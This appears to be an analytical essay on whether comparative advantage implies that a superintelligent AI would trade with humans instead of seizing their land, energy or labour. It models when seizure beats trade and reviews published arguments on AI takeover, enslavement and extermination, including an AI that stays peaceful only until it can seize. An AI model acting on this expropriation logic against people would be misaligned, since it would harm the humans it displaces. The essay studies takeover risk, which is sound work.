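# Gains from trade and gains from expropriation in arguments about AI and humans

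## What the law of comparative advantage proves

In economics, the principle of comparative advantage explains why two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at making everything. David Ricardo (1817) gave the best-known illustration, an imagined trade in cloth and wine between England and Portugal, in *On Foreign Trade*, a chapter of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. Eaton and Kortum (2012) point out in *Putting Ricardo to Work* that the typical textbook on international trade still presents this example in its first or second chapter. Some writers now apply the principle to artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every task. They argue, roughly, that an ASI, however capable, would do better by trading with humans than by having no dealings with them, and would therefore trade with them rather than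 take what they have.

The law of comparative advantage compares trade with autarky, in which a party lives only on what it makes from its own resources. A party strong enough to overpower its neighbour has a third option, expropriation, which means taking another party's output or endowment without consent or payment. A party's endowment is the land, energy, capital and labour it holds before any exchange. Because the law leaves expropriation out of the comparison, Ricardo's arithmetic can be correct without showing whether a stronger party would trade or seize.

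### Cloth for wine

In Ricardo's example, England needs the labour of 100 men for a year to make a certain quantity of cloth, and 120 men to make a certain quantity of wine. Portugal needs 90 men for the same cloth and 80 for the same wine. The two quantities, each called a lot here, exchange for each other.

| | Men needed for a lot of cloth | Men needed for a lot of wine | Wine given up to make a lot of cloth | Cloth given up to make a lot of wine |
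|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 | 0.83 lots | 1.20 lots |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 | 1.13 lots | 0.89 lots |

Suppose England and Portugal each want one lot of cloth and one of wine. Without trade, England needs 220 men to make both and Portugal needs 170. If England instead makes two lots of cloth, Portugal makes two lots of wine, and they trade one lot of cloth for one of wine, England needs only 200 men and Portugal only 160, a saving of 20 and 10. Together they consume what they did before with 360 men instead of 390, without anyone working harder or learning a new skill.

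Portugal needs fewer men for either good, so it has an absolute advantage in both, meaning that it can make more of each from the same resources. Portugal can still gain by buying cloth from England because the two countries have different opportunity costs, shown in the table's last two columns. A good's opportunity cost is the amount of another good that a party must give up to make one unit of it. The 90 men who would make a lot of cloth in Portugal could make 1.13 lots of wine there, while the 100 men who would make it in England could make only 0.83. England therefore has a comparative advantage in cloth, meaning that it makes cloth at a lower opportunity cost than Portugal does, and Portugal has a comparative advantage in wine. With two goods, no party can have the lower opportunity cost in both, because a party's opportunity cost for one good is the reciprocal of its opportunity cost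 for the other. The two parties' opportunity costs can, however, be equal. John Stuart Mill's *Of the Laws of Interchange between Nations* (1844) repeats a case in which England needs 150 days for each of two goods that Poland makes in 100 days apiece, and there the two countries have no reason to trade.

Historians of economics disagree about what Ricardo meant by his four numbers. Textbooks long treated them as the labour needed for one unit of cloth or wine. Bernhofen and Brown (2018), in *On the Genius Behind David Ricardo's 1817 Formulation of Comparative Advantage*, argue that the passage makes little logical sense on that reading. They follow Piero Sraffa's 1930 suggestion that the numbers are the labour in the quantities actually traded, which is why the example above uses lots. Morales Meoqui (2023) notes that the subtraction yielding 20 and 10 is Sraffa's and appears nowhere in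 Ricardo. He thinks Ricardo wanted only to show that labour does not fix the relative value of goods from different countries. He also doubts that Ricardo meant Portugal to be the more productive country, since the figures include labour that went into tools, buildings and raw materials. This dispute about Ricardo's intentions does not affect the inference about ASI, which depends only on the subtraction, and the subtraction is correct whoever did it first.

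### What the law assumes

The savings of 20 and 10 are relative to autarky, so autarky has to be available. England can fall back on the work of its 220 men only if it keeps the men, the fields and the looms. Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2011), in *Trade in the Shadow of Power*, observe that trade theory since Ricardo has assumed perfectly defined and costlessly enforced property rights, which they consider untenable between states that have no authority above them. The modern definition of the gains from trade includes the same assumption. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2018), in *The US Gains from Trade*, define the gain as what consumers would pay to avoid autarky, where a country starts out with its own labour, capital and land and "by definition, no foreign factors". This excludes a country that has seized its neighbour's land.

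Without the assumption, even the law's conclusion that trade is better than autarky can fail. Garfinkel and colleagues model two countries that arm themselves over a contested resource such as oil. They find a range of world prices at which both countries would be better off in autarky, because free trade increases their spending on arms by more than the gains from trade.

Exchange must also be voluntary. The gain is mutual because either side can refuse a price that would leave it worse off than it would be without trade. A ruler who had conquered both countries, and whom neither could refuse, would still have the English make cloth and the Portuguese make wine, since that takes 360 men rather than 390. But the ruler would decide who benefited from the 30 men saved, and how much of everything else the English and the Portuguese kept. The real trade between the two countries was somewhat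 like this. According to Watson (2015), it systematically favoured the English and was backed by gunboat diplomacy and the forced appropriation of Brazilian gold that slaves had mined. This history doesn't change the arithmetic, but it is a good reason not to read the example as a record of how a strong country treated a weaker one.

Ricardo also assumed that capital and labour stay in their own country. In his example, England trades the produce of 100 men for the produce of 80. He thought no such exchange could take place between Yorkshire and London, because capital would move to wherever it earned more. If capital moved as easily between countries, he wrote, it would be to the advantage of England's capitalists, and of consumers in both countries, that "the wine and the cloth should both be made in Portugal", and that the capital and labour used to make English cloth should move there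 too. On his figures, if English workers were as productive in Portugal as Portuguese workers, making two units of each good there would take 340 men. It would take 360 if each country specialised and traded, and 390 if each made both goods for itself. Trade between two separate producers is therefore the best arrangement in the example only if capital and labour cannot move.

In the passage, the English capitalists move their own property and keep the profits, so nobody is robbed. But the saving in labour comes from the move itself and is the same whoever owns the capital afterwards. Land, power stations and computer chips could likewise pass from human use to an ASI's use, and might well produce more there. Ricardo says English capital stayed at home partly because people were attached to their own country and partly because of the "fancied or real insecurity of capital" once it leaves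 its owner's control. Fear of losing one's property is therefore one of his reasons why countries trade goods instead of moving the means of making them.

Finally, trade costs have to be low. Mill set transport costs aside for convenience, and Autor's MIT lecture slides, *Trade and (Local) Labor Markets* (2026), list their absence among the limitations of Ricardo's model. Later economists added them by supposing that part of every cargo melts on the way, like an iceberg. If enough melts, each country makes some goods for itself that it would otherwise have imported. In Ricardo's example, England would give up to 1.2 lots of cloth for a lot of wine and Portugal would accept as little as 0.89, a ratio of 1.35. Losing about 14 per cent of the cargo in each direction would therefore eliminate the gains from trade (0.86 × 0.86 × 1.35 is roughly 1). For an ASI that hired people, explaining tasks,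 waiting for the results and checking them would reduce the gains in the same way.

### The price and the size of the gain

Ricardo has one lot of wine exchange for one lot of cloth, but the two countries could also gain at other prices, within limits set by their opportunity costs. England will not give more than 1.2 lots of cloth for a lot of wine, because it could make the wine at home by giving up that much cloth, and Portugal will not take less than 0.89 lots.

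| Price of a lot of wine, in lots of cloth | Men England saves on each lot of wine it buys | Men Portugal saves on each lot of cloth it buys |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 31 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 20 | 10 |
| 1.10 | 10 | 17 |
| 1.20 | 0 | 23 |

The price within this range depends on how much each side wants of the other's goods. In Mill's example, 10 yards of cloth take as much labour to make as 15 yards of linen in England and 20 in Germany, so the cloth can trade for anywhere between 15 and 20 yards of linen. In the extreme case he describes, Germany wants a fixed amount of cloth and would not take more at any price, while England still wants more linen. England has to keep lowering the price of its cloth until Germany has the entire gain and England is no better off than before they traded. Mill added that Germany would be wise to leave England a small gain so that English producers did not start making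 linen again. An ASI that had little use for human goods would be in Germany's position.

The law also leaves the size of the gain open. For the United States, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare review estimates of 2 to 8 per cent of GDP. Between very unequal parties, the stronger side's gain can be almost nothing relative to what it produces. In another of Ricardo's examples, two men both make hats and shoes, and one is a fifth better at hats and a third better at shoes. Suppose the weaker man can make 15 hats or 15 pairs of shoes in a week, and the better man 18 hats or 20 pairs. The better man gives up 1.11 pairs of shoes for each hat he makes. If he instead trades one pair for each of the weaker man's 15 hats, the least the weaker man would accept, he saves 1.67 pairs a week, about 8 per cent of what he can produce. If he were a thousand times more productive at both trades, his opportunity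 costs would be the same, so the law would still hold and he would still gain by trading for the hats. But he could save at most the same 1.67 pairs a week, when he could produce 20,000.

A gain of this kind can also disappear. Ricardo considered what would happen if the English discovered a better way of making wine, and concluded that they would stop importing it. On his figures, if the English needed about 89 men instead of 120 to make the same quantity of wine, the opportunity costs in the two countries would be equal and neither could gain from the exchange. Comparative advantage depends on both parties' production methods at a given time, so a party that keeps improving its methods may no longer gain from buying what it used to buy.

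A gain over autarky also need not be enough to live on. A people that can feed itself from its own fields can also feed itself while it trades, because it can refuse a bad price and go back to the fields. The land protects it only for as long as it keeps the land. Someone who owns only their labour has no such fallback, and their wage can be below the cost of staying alive without contradicting Ricardo's theory.

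## Adding seizure as a third option

Seizure is an old subject in economics, although most models of trade leave it out. Vilfredo Pareto divided human effort into producing goods and appropriating goods that others produce. Hirshleifer quotes him in *The Dark Side of the Force* and complains that economists then studied almost nothing but production and exchange. Adding seizure to Ricardo's comparison requires little extra arithmetic, but it changes which facts about the two parties matter.

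### An example with energy

The following example is original, and its numbers are invented. A strong party holds 100 units of energy and can turn each unit into either 10 of a good called R or 10 of a good called M. A weak party holds 10 units and can turn each into either 0.1 R or 1 M. Each party wants equal amounts of both goods, so its score is the number of pairs (one R and one M) it ends up with.

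In autarky, the strong party divides its energy evenly, makes 500 of each good and scores 500. The weak party has to put about 9.09 of its 10 units into R, the good it is worst at, and scores 0.91.

The strong party gives up 1 R for each M it makes, and the weak party gives up only 0.1 R. The weak party therefore has a comparative advantage in M, even though it makes only a tenth as much M per unit of energy. At any price between 0.1 and 1 R per M, neither party does worse than it would without trade.

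Suppose the price of one M is 0.5 R. The weak party makes 10 M, sells 6.67 of them for 3.33 R, and ends up with 3.33 pairs. The strong party makes 505 R and 495 M, and after the exchange it has 501.67 of each.

Now suppose the strong party can take the weak party's 10 units of energy without losing anything. It then has 110 units and makes 550 of each good.

| | Strong party's score | Weak party's score |
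|---|---|---|
| Autarky | 500 | 0.91 |
| Trade at 1 R per M (the strong party's own opportunity cost) | 500 | 5 |
| Trade at 0.5 R per M | 501.67 | 3.33 |
| Trade at 0.1 R per M (the worst price for the weak party) | 504.09 | 0.91 |
| Costless seizure of the weak party's energy | 550 | 0 |

Ricardo's conclusion holds in every trade row, since neither party scores less than it would alone. But the strong party gains more from costless seizure than from trade at any of these prices. Trade at 0.5 R adds 1.67 pairs to its score, while seizure adds 50, thirty times as much.

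Real seizures use up or destroy resources, so it helps to express these gains in energy. A unit of energy is worth 5 pairs to the strong party. Trade at 0.5 R is therefore worth a third of a unit, and a seizure with no losses is worth 10. The strong party gains more from seizure than from this trade unless seizure uses up or destroys more than about 9.67 of the 10 units. Even at the price worst for the weak party, that threshold is about 9.18.

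In this example, seizure raises total output. The two parties have 505 pairs between them at any of the three trade prices, while the strong party alone has 550 after a costless seizure, because it makes more from the same energy. Hirshleifer writes that predation only redistributes society's wealth, minus whatever the struggle wastes, which is true of stealing finished goods but not of seizure here. An argument that predation is wasteful therefore has to rest on the costs of the seizure itself.

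### The most that trade can save

The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Suppose the weak party has an endowment *e*. For each good, we can divide the amount the weak party makes from a unit of energy by the amount the strong party makes. The highest of these ratios, *b/a*, belongs to the good in which the weak party lags least. In the example, that good is M and the ratio is 1 to 10.

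In the trade most favourable to the strong party, the weak party puts its whole endowment into that good and hands over everything it makes for nothing. The strong party receives *e* × *b* of the good, which saves it the *e* × *b/a* units of energy it would have needed to make the same amount. It would save less if the weak party made some other good, because the ratio for that good is lower, or if it gave something in return. So no exchange of goods can be worth more to the strong party than *e* × *b/a* extra units of energy. In the example the limit is 1 unit, which would bring the strong party's score to 505.

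Seizure gives the strong party *e*, less whatever share of it the seizure destroys and whatever the strong party spends on taking it. If *d* is the share destroyed and *c* is the spending, seizure yields *e*(1 − *d*) − *c*. It beats every possible exchange of goods whenever

*d* + *c/e* < 1 − *b/a*.

In the example, seizure is therefore the better choice at any price if destruction and spending total less than nine tenths of the endowment.

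The strong party's wealth does not appear in this inequality. A party with a million units of energy would still gain more from taking 10 units than from trading with their owner, if taking them used little energy. Both gains would be tiny relative to its wealth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a similar point in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and he compares asking an ASI to leave that light alone to asking a man with $170 billion for $77. He writes that comparative advantage does not imply that the Earth can produce more of what an ASI values from its sunlight than the ASI could. In the terms used here, Ricardo's theory does not require *b/a* to be 1 or more. His historical example is the European arrival in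 the Americas, where the labour of the people living there "wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on".

Absolute advantage doesn't affect whether two parties can gain over autarky, but it largely determines whether the strong party would gain more from seizure than from trade. Suppose the strong party becomes a hundred times more productive and makes 1,000 of either good from a unit of energy. Its opportunity costs stay the same, so the range of possible prices does too. At 0.5 R per M, the weak party still scores 3.33 and the strong party still gains 1.67 pairs from the trade. But the strong party now scores 50,000 in autarky, and seizing the 10 units of energy would add up to 5,000 pairs. This trade would be the better choice only if seizure wasted more than 9.99 of the 10 units.

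The inequality is much less decisive when the two sides are nearly equally productive. In Ricardo's example, English labour makes nine tenths as much cloth as the same amount of Portuguese labour. At that ratio, a seizure that wastes more than a tenth of what it takes may be worse than trade, depending on the price at which the two sides trade.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a short online essay, uses more lopsided numbers. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person trades one video for two hamburgers, the person gets two hamburgers for the energy it takes them to make one, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules that the person spent on one. Here *b/a* is 1 in 500, so trading goods could save the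 AI at most 20 joules for every 10,000 the person has.

The essay also seems to overstate how much risk the AI would accept. It supposes that the person can make a hundred videos in a day and that the world will last only that day, and concludes that the AI would attempt a seizure even with a one in fifty thousand chance of success. That chance of gaining a million joules is worth 20 joules on average, whereas buying all hundred videos at two hamburgers each would save the AI 1,000 joules. By the essay's figures, the chance of success would have to be better than one in a thousand, and higher still if a failed attempt harmed the AI in any way besides losing it the trade.

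### Where the bound fails

The scores in the example count only what each party has for itself. An ASI that cared about people might leave them their energy, but then the case for peace would rest on its values, not on the gains from trade. A stronger party that cares only about its own score can still do better by trading than by seizing if one of several further premises is true.

The weak party may be able to make something that the strong party cannot. The limit of *e* × *b/a* assumes that the strong party could produce the same goods itself. If it could make no M, it would score 0 on its own, because it would have 1,000 R and no M to match them. Trading at 1 R per M would get it 5 M, and both parties would score 5. Seizing the weak party's energy would gain it nothing, since it could only make more R. But it could take the M once the weak party had made it, or force the weak party to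 make it. A strong party that cannot make M therefore has a reason to keep the weak party working, but not necessarily to give it anything in return.

The endowment may lose value when someone else takes it over. Land and energy are transferable resources, which keep their value under a new owner, but a person's skill and willingness to work may not survive a conquest. *AGI & War*, another online essay, argues that this is why the United States does not seize Mexico. Most of the value of production comes from people, who are hard to control, and an invasion would destroy much of what the invader wanted. The essay predicts that this protection will disappear once AI can do people's work cheaply, because people will then live on income from property, which is easy to steal. In the example, if only a twentieth of the weak party's endowment survived the transfer, even a costless seizure would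 yield half a unit. That is more than the strong party gains from trade at 0.5 R but less than it gains at 0.1 R.

Seizure may use up or destroy too much, and it may fail. The risk of failure matters most when the strong party could also lose its own endowment. Suppose it judges a gamble by its average score, and the alternative is trade at 0.5 R. If it would lose only that trade by failing, it should attempt a seizure that uses up and destroys nothing whenever the chance of success is better than about one in thirty. If it would also lose all 100 of its own units, the chance has to be better than 91 per cent. Economists have included such losses in models of trade. Anderton, Anderton and Carter (1999), in *Economic Activity in the Shadow of Conflict*, add predation to a Ricardian economy and find that the gains from trade can subdue conflict, though this uses some resources. Under other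 conditions, the incentive to take is so strong that nobody specialises or trades.

Others may punish the strong party for seizure. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) models a misaligned ASI, one whose goals differ from those its makers or users intend. It needs zinc that humans own and can either buy or steal it. Thompson assumes that the ASI gains more from unpunished theft than from buying, because it avoids paying. If humans can punish theft harshly enough, for example by limiting the ASI's electricity, it does better to buy. But the threat works only if humans would carry it out, and in the model they do so only when punishing would hurt them less than tolerating the theft. In the energy example, a penalty worth more than 9.67 units would make trade at 0.5 R the better choice.

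The weak party may also be willing to sell its endowment. The bound covers only exchanges in which each party uses its own energy and trades what it makes. If energy is also for sale, the possible gains are much larger. Alone, the weak party turns its 10 units into 0.91 pairs, which the strong party could make with 0.18 units. The strong party could therefore offer slightly more than 0.91 pairs for all 10 units. The weak party would be better off than in autarky, and the strong party would score about 549, almost as much as after a costless seizure. At that price, buying would be better for the strong party than a seizure that wasted more than 0.18 units. The English capitalists in Ricardo's passage on Portugal would gain in a similar way.

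But a sale has its own problems. The weak party could hold out for a much higher price, which would make seizure more attractive again. A party that hands over the energy for a promise of later payments can no longer support itself if the payments stop. A commenter on *Comparative advantage and AI*, an online post that rejects the argument from trade, points out that colonists in North America traded widely with Native Americans for furs and deerskins and bought large tracts of land from them. The post's author replies that this trade was very minor relative to the theft.

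Finally, the example covers a single period. If the energy is a yearly supply, such as the output of a solar farm, a strong party that trades gains its third of a unit every year, while one that has seized the farm gains 10 units a year. Repetition alone therefore doesn't favour trade, but it can if seizure reduces what the strong party receives later, for example because the weak party stops producing things it expects to lose.

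### The opposite error

Some people make the reverse mistake and conclude that an ASI would seize what humans have because it would be stronger. They assume, without showing it, that seizure would take few or no resources. In the energy example, the strong party's strength is in production, and seizure takes no resources only by assumption. Hirshleifer distinguishes the technology of production from the technology of struggle. The techniques for tilling land differ from those for capturing and defending it, and a party can be far ahead in one without being equally far ahead in the other.

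An ASI that surpassed humans at nearly every task would presumably be better at fighting too. As it became more productive, it would also need less energy to make weapons. If the weapons for a seizure took 5 units of energy when it made 10 goods per unit, they would take 0.05 units when it made 1,000. But higher productivity would not necessarily reduce the damage from fighting or the risk of retaliation. A war could still destroy half the power stations, and rival AI systems that had improved just as fast could still punish the attacker.

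An AI would also have to acquire the power to seize resources. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), by the economist Joshua Gans, examines Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI told to make paperclips that turns the Earth into them. Gans observes that the story implicitly assumes the AI will develop a way to appropriate other people's resources. In his model, power requires investment, and the AI must take enough from weak humans before it can take from strong ones. He adds that philosophers usually imagine the AI starting out by persuading humans or trading services with them. If so, an AI might trade peacefully for a time because it could not yet seize anything, and its early conduct would be poor evidence of what it would do later.

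Another exchange in the comments on *Comparative advantage and AI* depends heavily on costs that nobody has measured. One commenter rejects the view that a vastly more powerful party will rationally wipe out a weaker one instead of trading with it, and uses mosquitoes as a counterexample. The commenter argues that humans would gladly give mosquitoes stored blood if they stopped biting people, that this would cost less than eradicating them, and that the deal doesn't happen only because mosquitoes cannot make agreements. Future technology might make eradication cheaper, but it might also make stored blood cheaper, so the choice depends on their relative cost. An opponent replies that people occupy land and use energy that an ASI could use for computers, and that it would spend resources on killing them only once but benefit essentially forever.

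Both commenters compare the right quantities. The opponent's reply has the same structure as the inequality above, with humanity's land and energy as *e*. But in estimating what an AI would lose by trying to kill everyone, he counts only the resources needed, which he says are orders of magnitude fewer than humans now use. He leaves out the chance of failure and the response of other powerful AI systems. The mosquito example has no equivalent of *e*, since people do not want anything that mosquitoes own.

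Thompson concludes that superior strength would lead to total confiscation only if humans could neither punish the ASI nor move to a rival's territory, and the ASI cared little about the future. He also considers an ASI that has only one chance to take from people. They could refuse to produce more than they need to live on, and he argues that the ASI would then pay in advance for more, provided it was patient enough to wait for delivery. But an ASI that doesn't confiscate everything won't necessarily trade. When Thompson's ASI is too strong to punish and can take from the same people repeatedly, it never trades. If it is patient, it takes part of what they produce every year and gives them nothing in return.

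Comparative advantage appears in a footnote to this argument, as a reason for the ASI to leave zinc production to humans and use its own processing power for harder problems. Used this way, it explains why human output would be worth taxing, but not why anyone would pay for it. The ASI in the model takes only zinc and never considers seizing the mines and running them itself. In the energy example, taking everything the weak party makes would be worth 1 unit of energy to the strong party, while taking the energy itself would be worth 10.

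## Which comparison published arguments make

Writers have applied comparative advantage to AI since about 2010. Some of those who find it reassuring conclude that a far more capable AI would live peacefully with humans because it could gain by trading with them. Others conclude only that people would still have work to do, and assume that people keep what they own. Both groups compare trade with no trade (autarky). Most critics, and a few optimists, instead compare trade with seizing what humans own.

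When a short passage leaves it unclear which argument a writer is making, a reader can ask whether the conclusion is meant to hold even if an AI could easily take people's land and energy. It has to hold in that case if the writer is using Ricardo to show that AI will be peaceful, but not if the writer expects jobs for humans in a country with courts and police.

The texts discussed here came from leads already known and from seven web searches, which did not cover preprint servers or the news. Most are blog posts and forum discussions. They are not a representative sample, so the number of texts making an argument does not show how common it is. The searches found no systematic count of these arguments, but they did not look for one specifically.

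### Peace inferred from the gains from trade

The economist Robert Murphy gives the clearest first-hand statement in *I Will Fear No Evil* (2015), a blog post answering the blogger Scott Alexander's writing on the dangers of superintelligent machines. Murphy complained that Alexander and his readers had said a great deal about whether such machines could kill everyone and very little about whether they would choose to. He thought that billions of people would be useful to a program that needs hardware. He argued that a machine that had read Ricardo would realise it could achieve its goals more efficiently by concentrating on what it did best, such as refining fusion reactors or proving theorems. Murphy is comparing trade with autarky, in which the machine does everything for itself.

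Murphy considers one kind of seizure, slavery. He ranks it above genocide but below self-ownership, because he thinks it makes almost everyone poorer. He writes that it left the average white Southerner in 1859 worse off, and that plantation owners gained less than one might think because they had to pay slave traders. But an AI that enslaved people itself would have no trader to pay, and it would have no reason to care that slavery made bystanders poorer. Land and energy would keep their value in an AI's hands, but Murphy addresses them only with an analogy, asking whether it ever occurs to anyone to wipe out horses so that they don't use up the Earth's resources.

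His readers disputed the analogy. One replied that people had largely done this already, when engines replaced working horses. Murphy asked for figures, accepted that the number of horses in the United States had fallen, and put the drop at 60 per cent at most. Another doubted that comparative advantage helps someone whose body the other party could turn into something more useful. Murphy answered with a joke about his readers' low regard for horses and did not address the objection.

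Other first-hand statements appear in comment threads. In a LessWrong thread that seems to date from 2010, one commenter argued that an AI could be better than humans at everything and still gain by trading with them, since it could not do everything at once. In a similar discussion among readers of David Friedman's *How can AI make us worse off*, one reader held that comparative advantage would keep applying to AIs until they stopped following the rules of the human economy, and asked why they would stop. Someone objected that the difference in ability would be too great. The reply was that the human workforce is a powerful and adaptable resource, that eliminating it would use up other resources, and that it might fight back.

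The argument that a weaker party might fight back depends on how much the stronger party would lose in a conflict, which Ricardo's argument does not address. Large enough losses can make trade the better choice for the stronger party. People who cite Ricardo as a reason to expect peace may often be assuming such losses without saying so. If so, they are less confused than they sound, but they still need evidence that the losses would be large enough.

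In this sample, critics mention the argument for peace more often than anyone makes it, and they rarely say who holds it. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* attributes it to "some", and Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, reports it as one side of an exchange that sometimes comes up in discussions of advanced AI. One LessWrong reader called the appeal to comparative advantage quite common among economists, but he objected that AI could do whole jobs for lower wages than any human, so he may have been thinking of the argument about employment instead.

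### Arguments about jobs and wages

Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of tasks people can, would still leave some work to humans. He observes that workers have received 50 to 60 per cent of national income for at least 200 years, although machines have taken over almost everything that people did for a living in 1800. He also thinks that low-skilled workers have already faced something like AGI. Population growth, cities and better communications have brought tens or hundreds of millions of more capable people into their labour market, yet low-skilled workers' incomes have risen. A highly skilled person can't work on an assembly line and teach at a university at the same time, so one of those jobs is left for someone else. Tabarrok argues that AGI systems would also face limits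 and so would not take every job.

One weakness of the precedent is that the more capable workers needed food and housing just as the others did. A reader of Tabarrok's article pointed out that AGI would make human labour nearly worthless if it were easy to copy and cheaper than keeping a person alive, even if it were not free. In a follow-up about horses, Tabarrok granted that higher wages are not guaranteed. He expects people to do better than horses partly because humans will own the AIs and spend the proceeds on things that other humans make. His forecast therefore depends on secure property, which he assumes.

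An article published by Econlib, an economics website, in about May 2026 describes a master weaver who does everything twice as fast as his apprentice. The apprentice still winds the bobbins, because every hour the master spent winding would be an hour away from the loom. The article applies this to radiology, arguing that software may read chest X-rays better than a radiologist does, but the computing power needed to talk to patients and weigh findings could instead be used to read thousands of other scans, so the radiologist keeps that work.

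The article concedes that wages would fall if computing power became cheap enough, but it doubts that this will happen, mainly on the grounds that chips are close to their physical limits. The cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024, while shrinking transistors from today's 48 nanometres to the width of a carbon atom would supposedly allow only another 140-fold improvement. This is weak evidence. The 140 is a ratio of lengths, but transistors cover an area, so the possible gain in density would be nearer the square of that number. Transistors also shrank by far less than 280-fold in those two years, so most of the saving must have come from other improvements.

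Other writers in this debate accept the comparison with autarky but disagree about how much it should reassure workers. Daigle, in *Don't trust the robots, even if they won't steal your job*, quotes the writer David Oks, who holds that people will be employed as long as adding a human to an AI's work improves the result. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* (2026) replies that ordinary workers could still end up worse off even if Oks is right. In the LessWrong discussion *Will we ever run out of new jobs*, one contributor imagines a person who needs one minute to check a document's spelling and two to choose the colours of a graph, and an AI that needs one microsecond and two. They have nothing to gain from trade because the ratio between the two tasks is the same for both, but such an exact match would be a coincidence. The contributor is more worried that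 people would not earn enough from trading with AIs to stay alive.

*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* rejects the economist Noah Smith's version of the jobs argument because economic models make simplifying assumptions that may fail once AI is everywhere. Friedman expects people with wealth to gain from AI and people with only their labour to lose, and notes that Ricardo, the economist credited with the theory of comparative advantage, recognised this possibility two centuries ago. Tabarrok's article opens with a quotation from Ricardo that makes the same point.

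These writers disagree about wages, but their employment arguments all assume that AIs would leave people's property alone. That is reasonable, since an argument about next decade's labour market can assume that theft will still be illegal. But because these arguments assume that AIs would respect property, they aren't evidence that AIs would do so.

### From jobs to safety

An online tool posted by Seb Krier, who works on frontier policy at Google DeepMind, shows how easily readers move from one claim to the other. The tool divides work between ten humans and ten AIs and shows that the humans still have something to do even when the AIs are much better at everything. In one scenario, the humans make furniture, sell crafts and give each other therapy. Krier added in a reply under his post that this was not enough to ensure human flourishing, which would depend on other mechanisms.

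*Comparative advantage and AI* was a response to this tool. The post says that Krier apparently endorses the idea that humans will have jobs alongside ASI, and in the next sentence turns to the old argument that comparative advantage makes advanced AI automatically safe. Some readers objected that Krier had been talking about AGI and the labour market. The author replied that the tool has a section on ASI, but conceded that part of his post might seem unfair to Krier. He added that he had seen other people claim that comparative advantage means everything will be fine.

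A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, who is sceptical that comparative advantage would keep wages up, replied that the post had attacked a position nobody held. "Nobody" is too strong, since Murphy held something very close to it, but the reply does seem to describe Krier fairly, given his own caveat. The writer set aside the question of whether AI might kill everyone before discussing wages, which is a simple way to prevent this misunderstanding.

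Supporters of the argument can make the same leap. One online author reasons that if humans stayed competitive at most tasks, AIs would want to trade with them or enslave them rather than kill them or let them starve. But an AI that could enslave humans would not need to pay them for their work.

### Who noticed the missing option

The earliest diagnosis of this problem among these texts is in a reply in the LessWrong thread from about 2010. The reply explained that comparative advantage shows why trading with an inefficient agent is better than ignoring it. An AI that could convert people into something else would instead be choosing between trading with them and converting them, and it would convert them if that took few resources and produced something much more efficient. The reply added that societies today mostly lack this option, so leaving it out of the argument has done little harm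 so far.

Another commenter in that thread listed two conditions that trade between humans and a superintelligence would probably fail to meet. Transaction costs would have to be small, and the superintelligence would have to be unable to build a better trading partner out of the humans' component parts.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, the essay about hamburgers and cat videos, seems to date from 2013, judging by its comments. It separates the two arguments well, concluding that comparative advantage will lead an AI to trade with people who already have guarantees against seizure, but that it gives people without them no additional security.

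One reader replied that the essay would read the same with "foreign nation" or "competing company" in place of "AI", and that anyone who accepted it should first explain why the world has not turned into one big monopoly. Others answered that no company or country is 500 times better than its neighbours at everything. One of them argued that if a rich oil field were found under someone's land, an oil company would buy the land or, if no law prevented it, force the owner off, and would hardly trade oil-drilling services with the owner.

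Another reader found a gap in the essay's example. An AI can steal joules only if they are transferable, in which case it can also buy them. It could use 15 joules to make three hamburgers, sell them for 100 joules, and make its cat video with 20 of those. The person would get three hamburgers for 100 joules instead of two for 10,000, and both would do better than in the essay's trade of hamburgers for videos. However, the AI would gain still more by taking all of the person's joules if it could do so safely and with little effort.

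Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy surveyed responses to catastrophic AGI risk, and one of them quoted the survey's passage on trade in the same thread. They note that the argument for peace depends on AGIs lacking either the will or the opportunity to eliminate humans and trade with better partners instead. They also cite Gregory Clark's history of working horses in Britain, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million in 1924. Clark writes that there was always some wage at which all of those horses could have kept working, but it would not have paid for their feed.

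The diagnosis was several years old when Murphy published his post in 2015, and people have had to repeat it since. The fullest version is *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, which the LessWrong user sherrinford posted on 30 September 2024 in response to Yudkowsky's essay about sunlight. Sherrinford agrees with Yudkowsky that Ricardo's law would not save horses from the glue factory, but thinks this wording makes the law sound as if it had failed. In sherrinford's view, the law never applied to horses, because they did not choose to trade with their owners and could not leave.

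Sherrinford imagines a dictator of England who conquers Portugal. Specialisation would still increase what the two countries could produce together, but the Portuguese could no longer go back to supporting themselves and would have to obey or die. The post similarly argues that Europeans could have become richer by trading with Native Americans than without trade, and might have become richer still by taking their land. Much of the confusion about AI comes from reading the claim that trade brings gains as a denial that expropriation could bring more.

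One reader of the post pointed out that American horses had not died out. By his figures, there were about 20 million in 1912, 4.5 million in 1959 and 6.65 million recently. He suggested that people keep them now because they enjoy riding, which would mean that horses recovered because of human tastes and not the value of their work. Sherrinford had remarked that an ASI could force people to produce things if they made better use of sunlight than it did. Another reader disagreed, arguing that an ASI with better solar panels and automated farms would get far more out of the same light. Sherrinford agreed that an ASI probably wouldn't care enough about human output to force anyone to produce it.

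A third reader accused critics like sherrinford of assuming, rather than showing, that the theory doesn't apply. He argued that what matters is what the ASI would give up by doing humans' work itself, and that nobody yet knows what else it could do with its time. Someone replied with six conditions for comparative advantage to hold, including low transport costs, constant returns to scale and good information on both sides. Secure property was not among them, and although the post was about coercion, the discussion returned to jobs and whether wages would be enough to live on.

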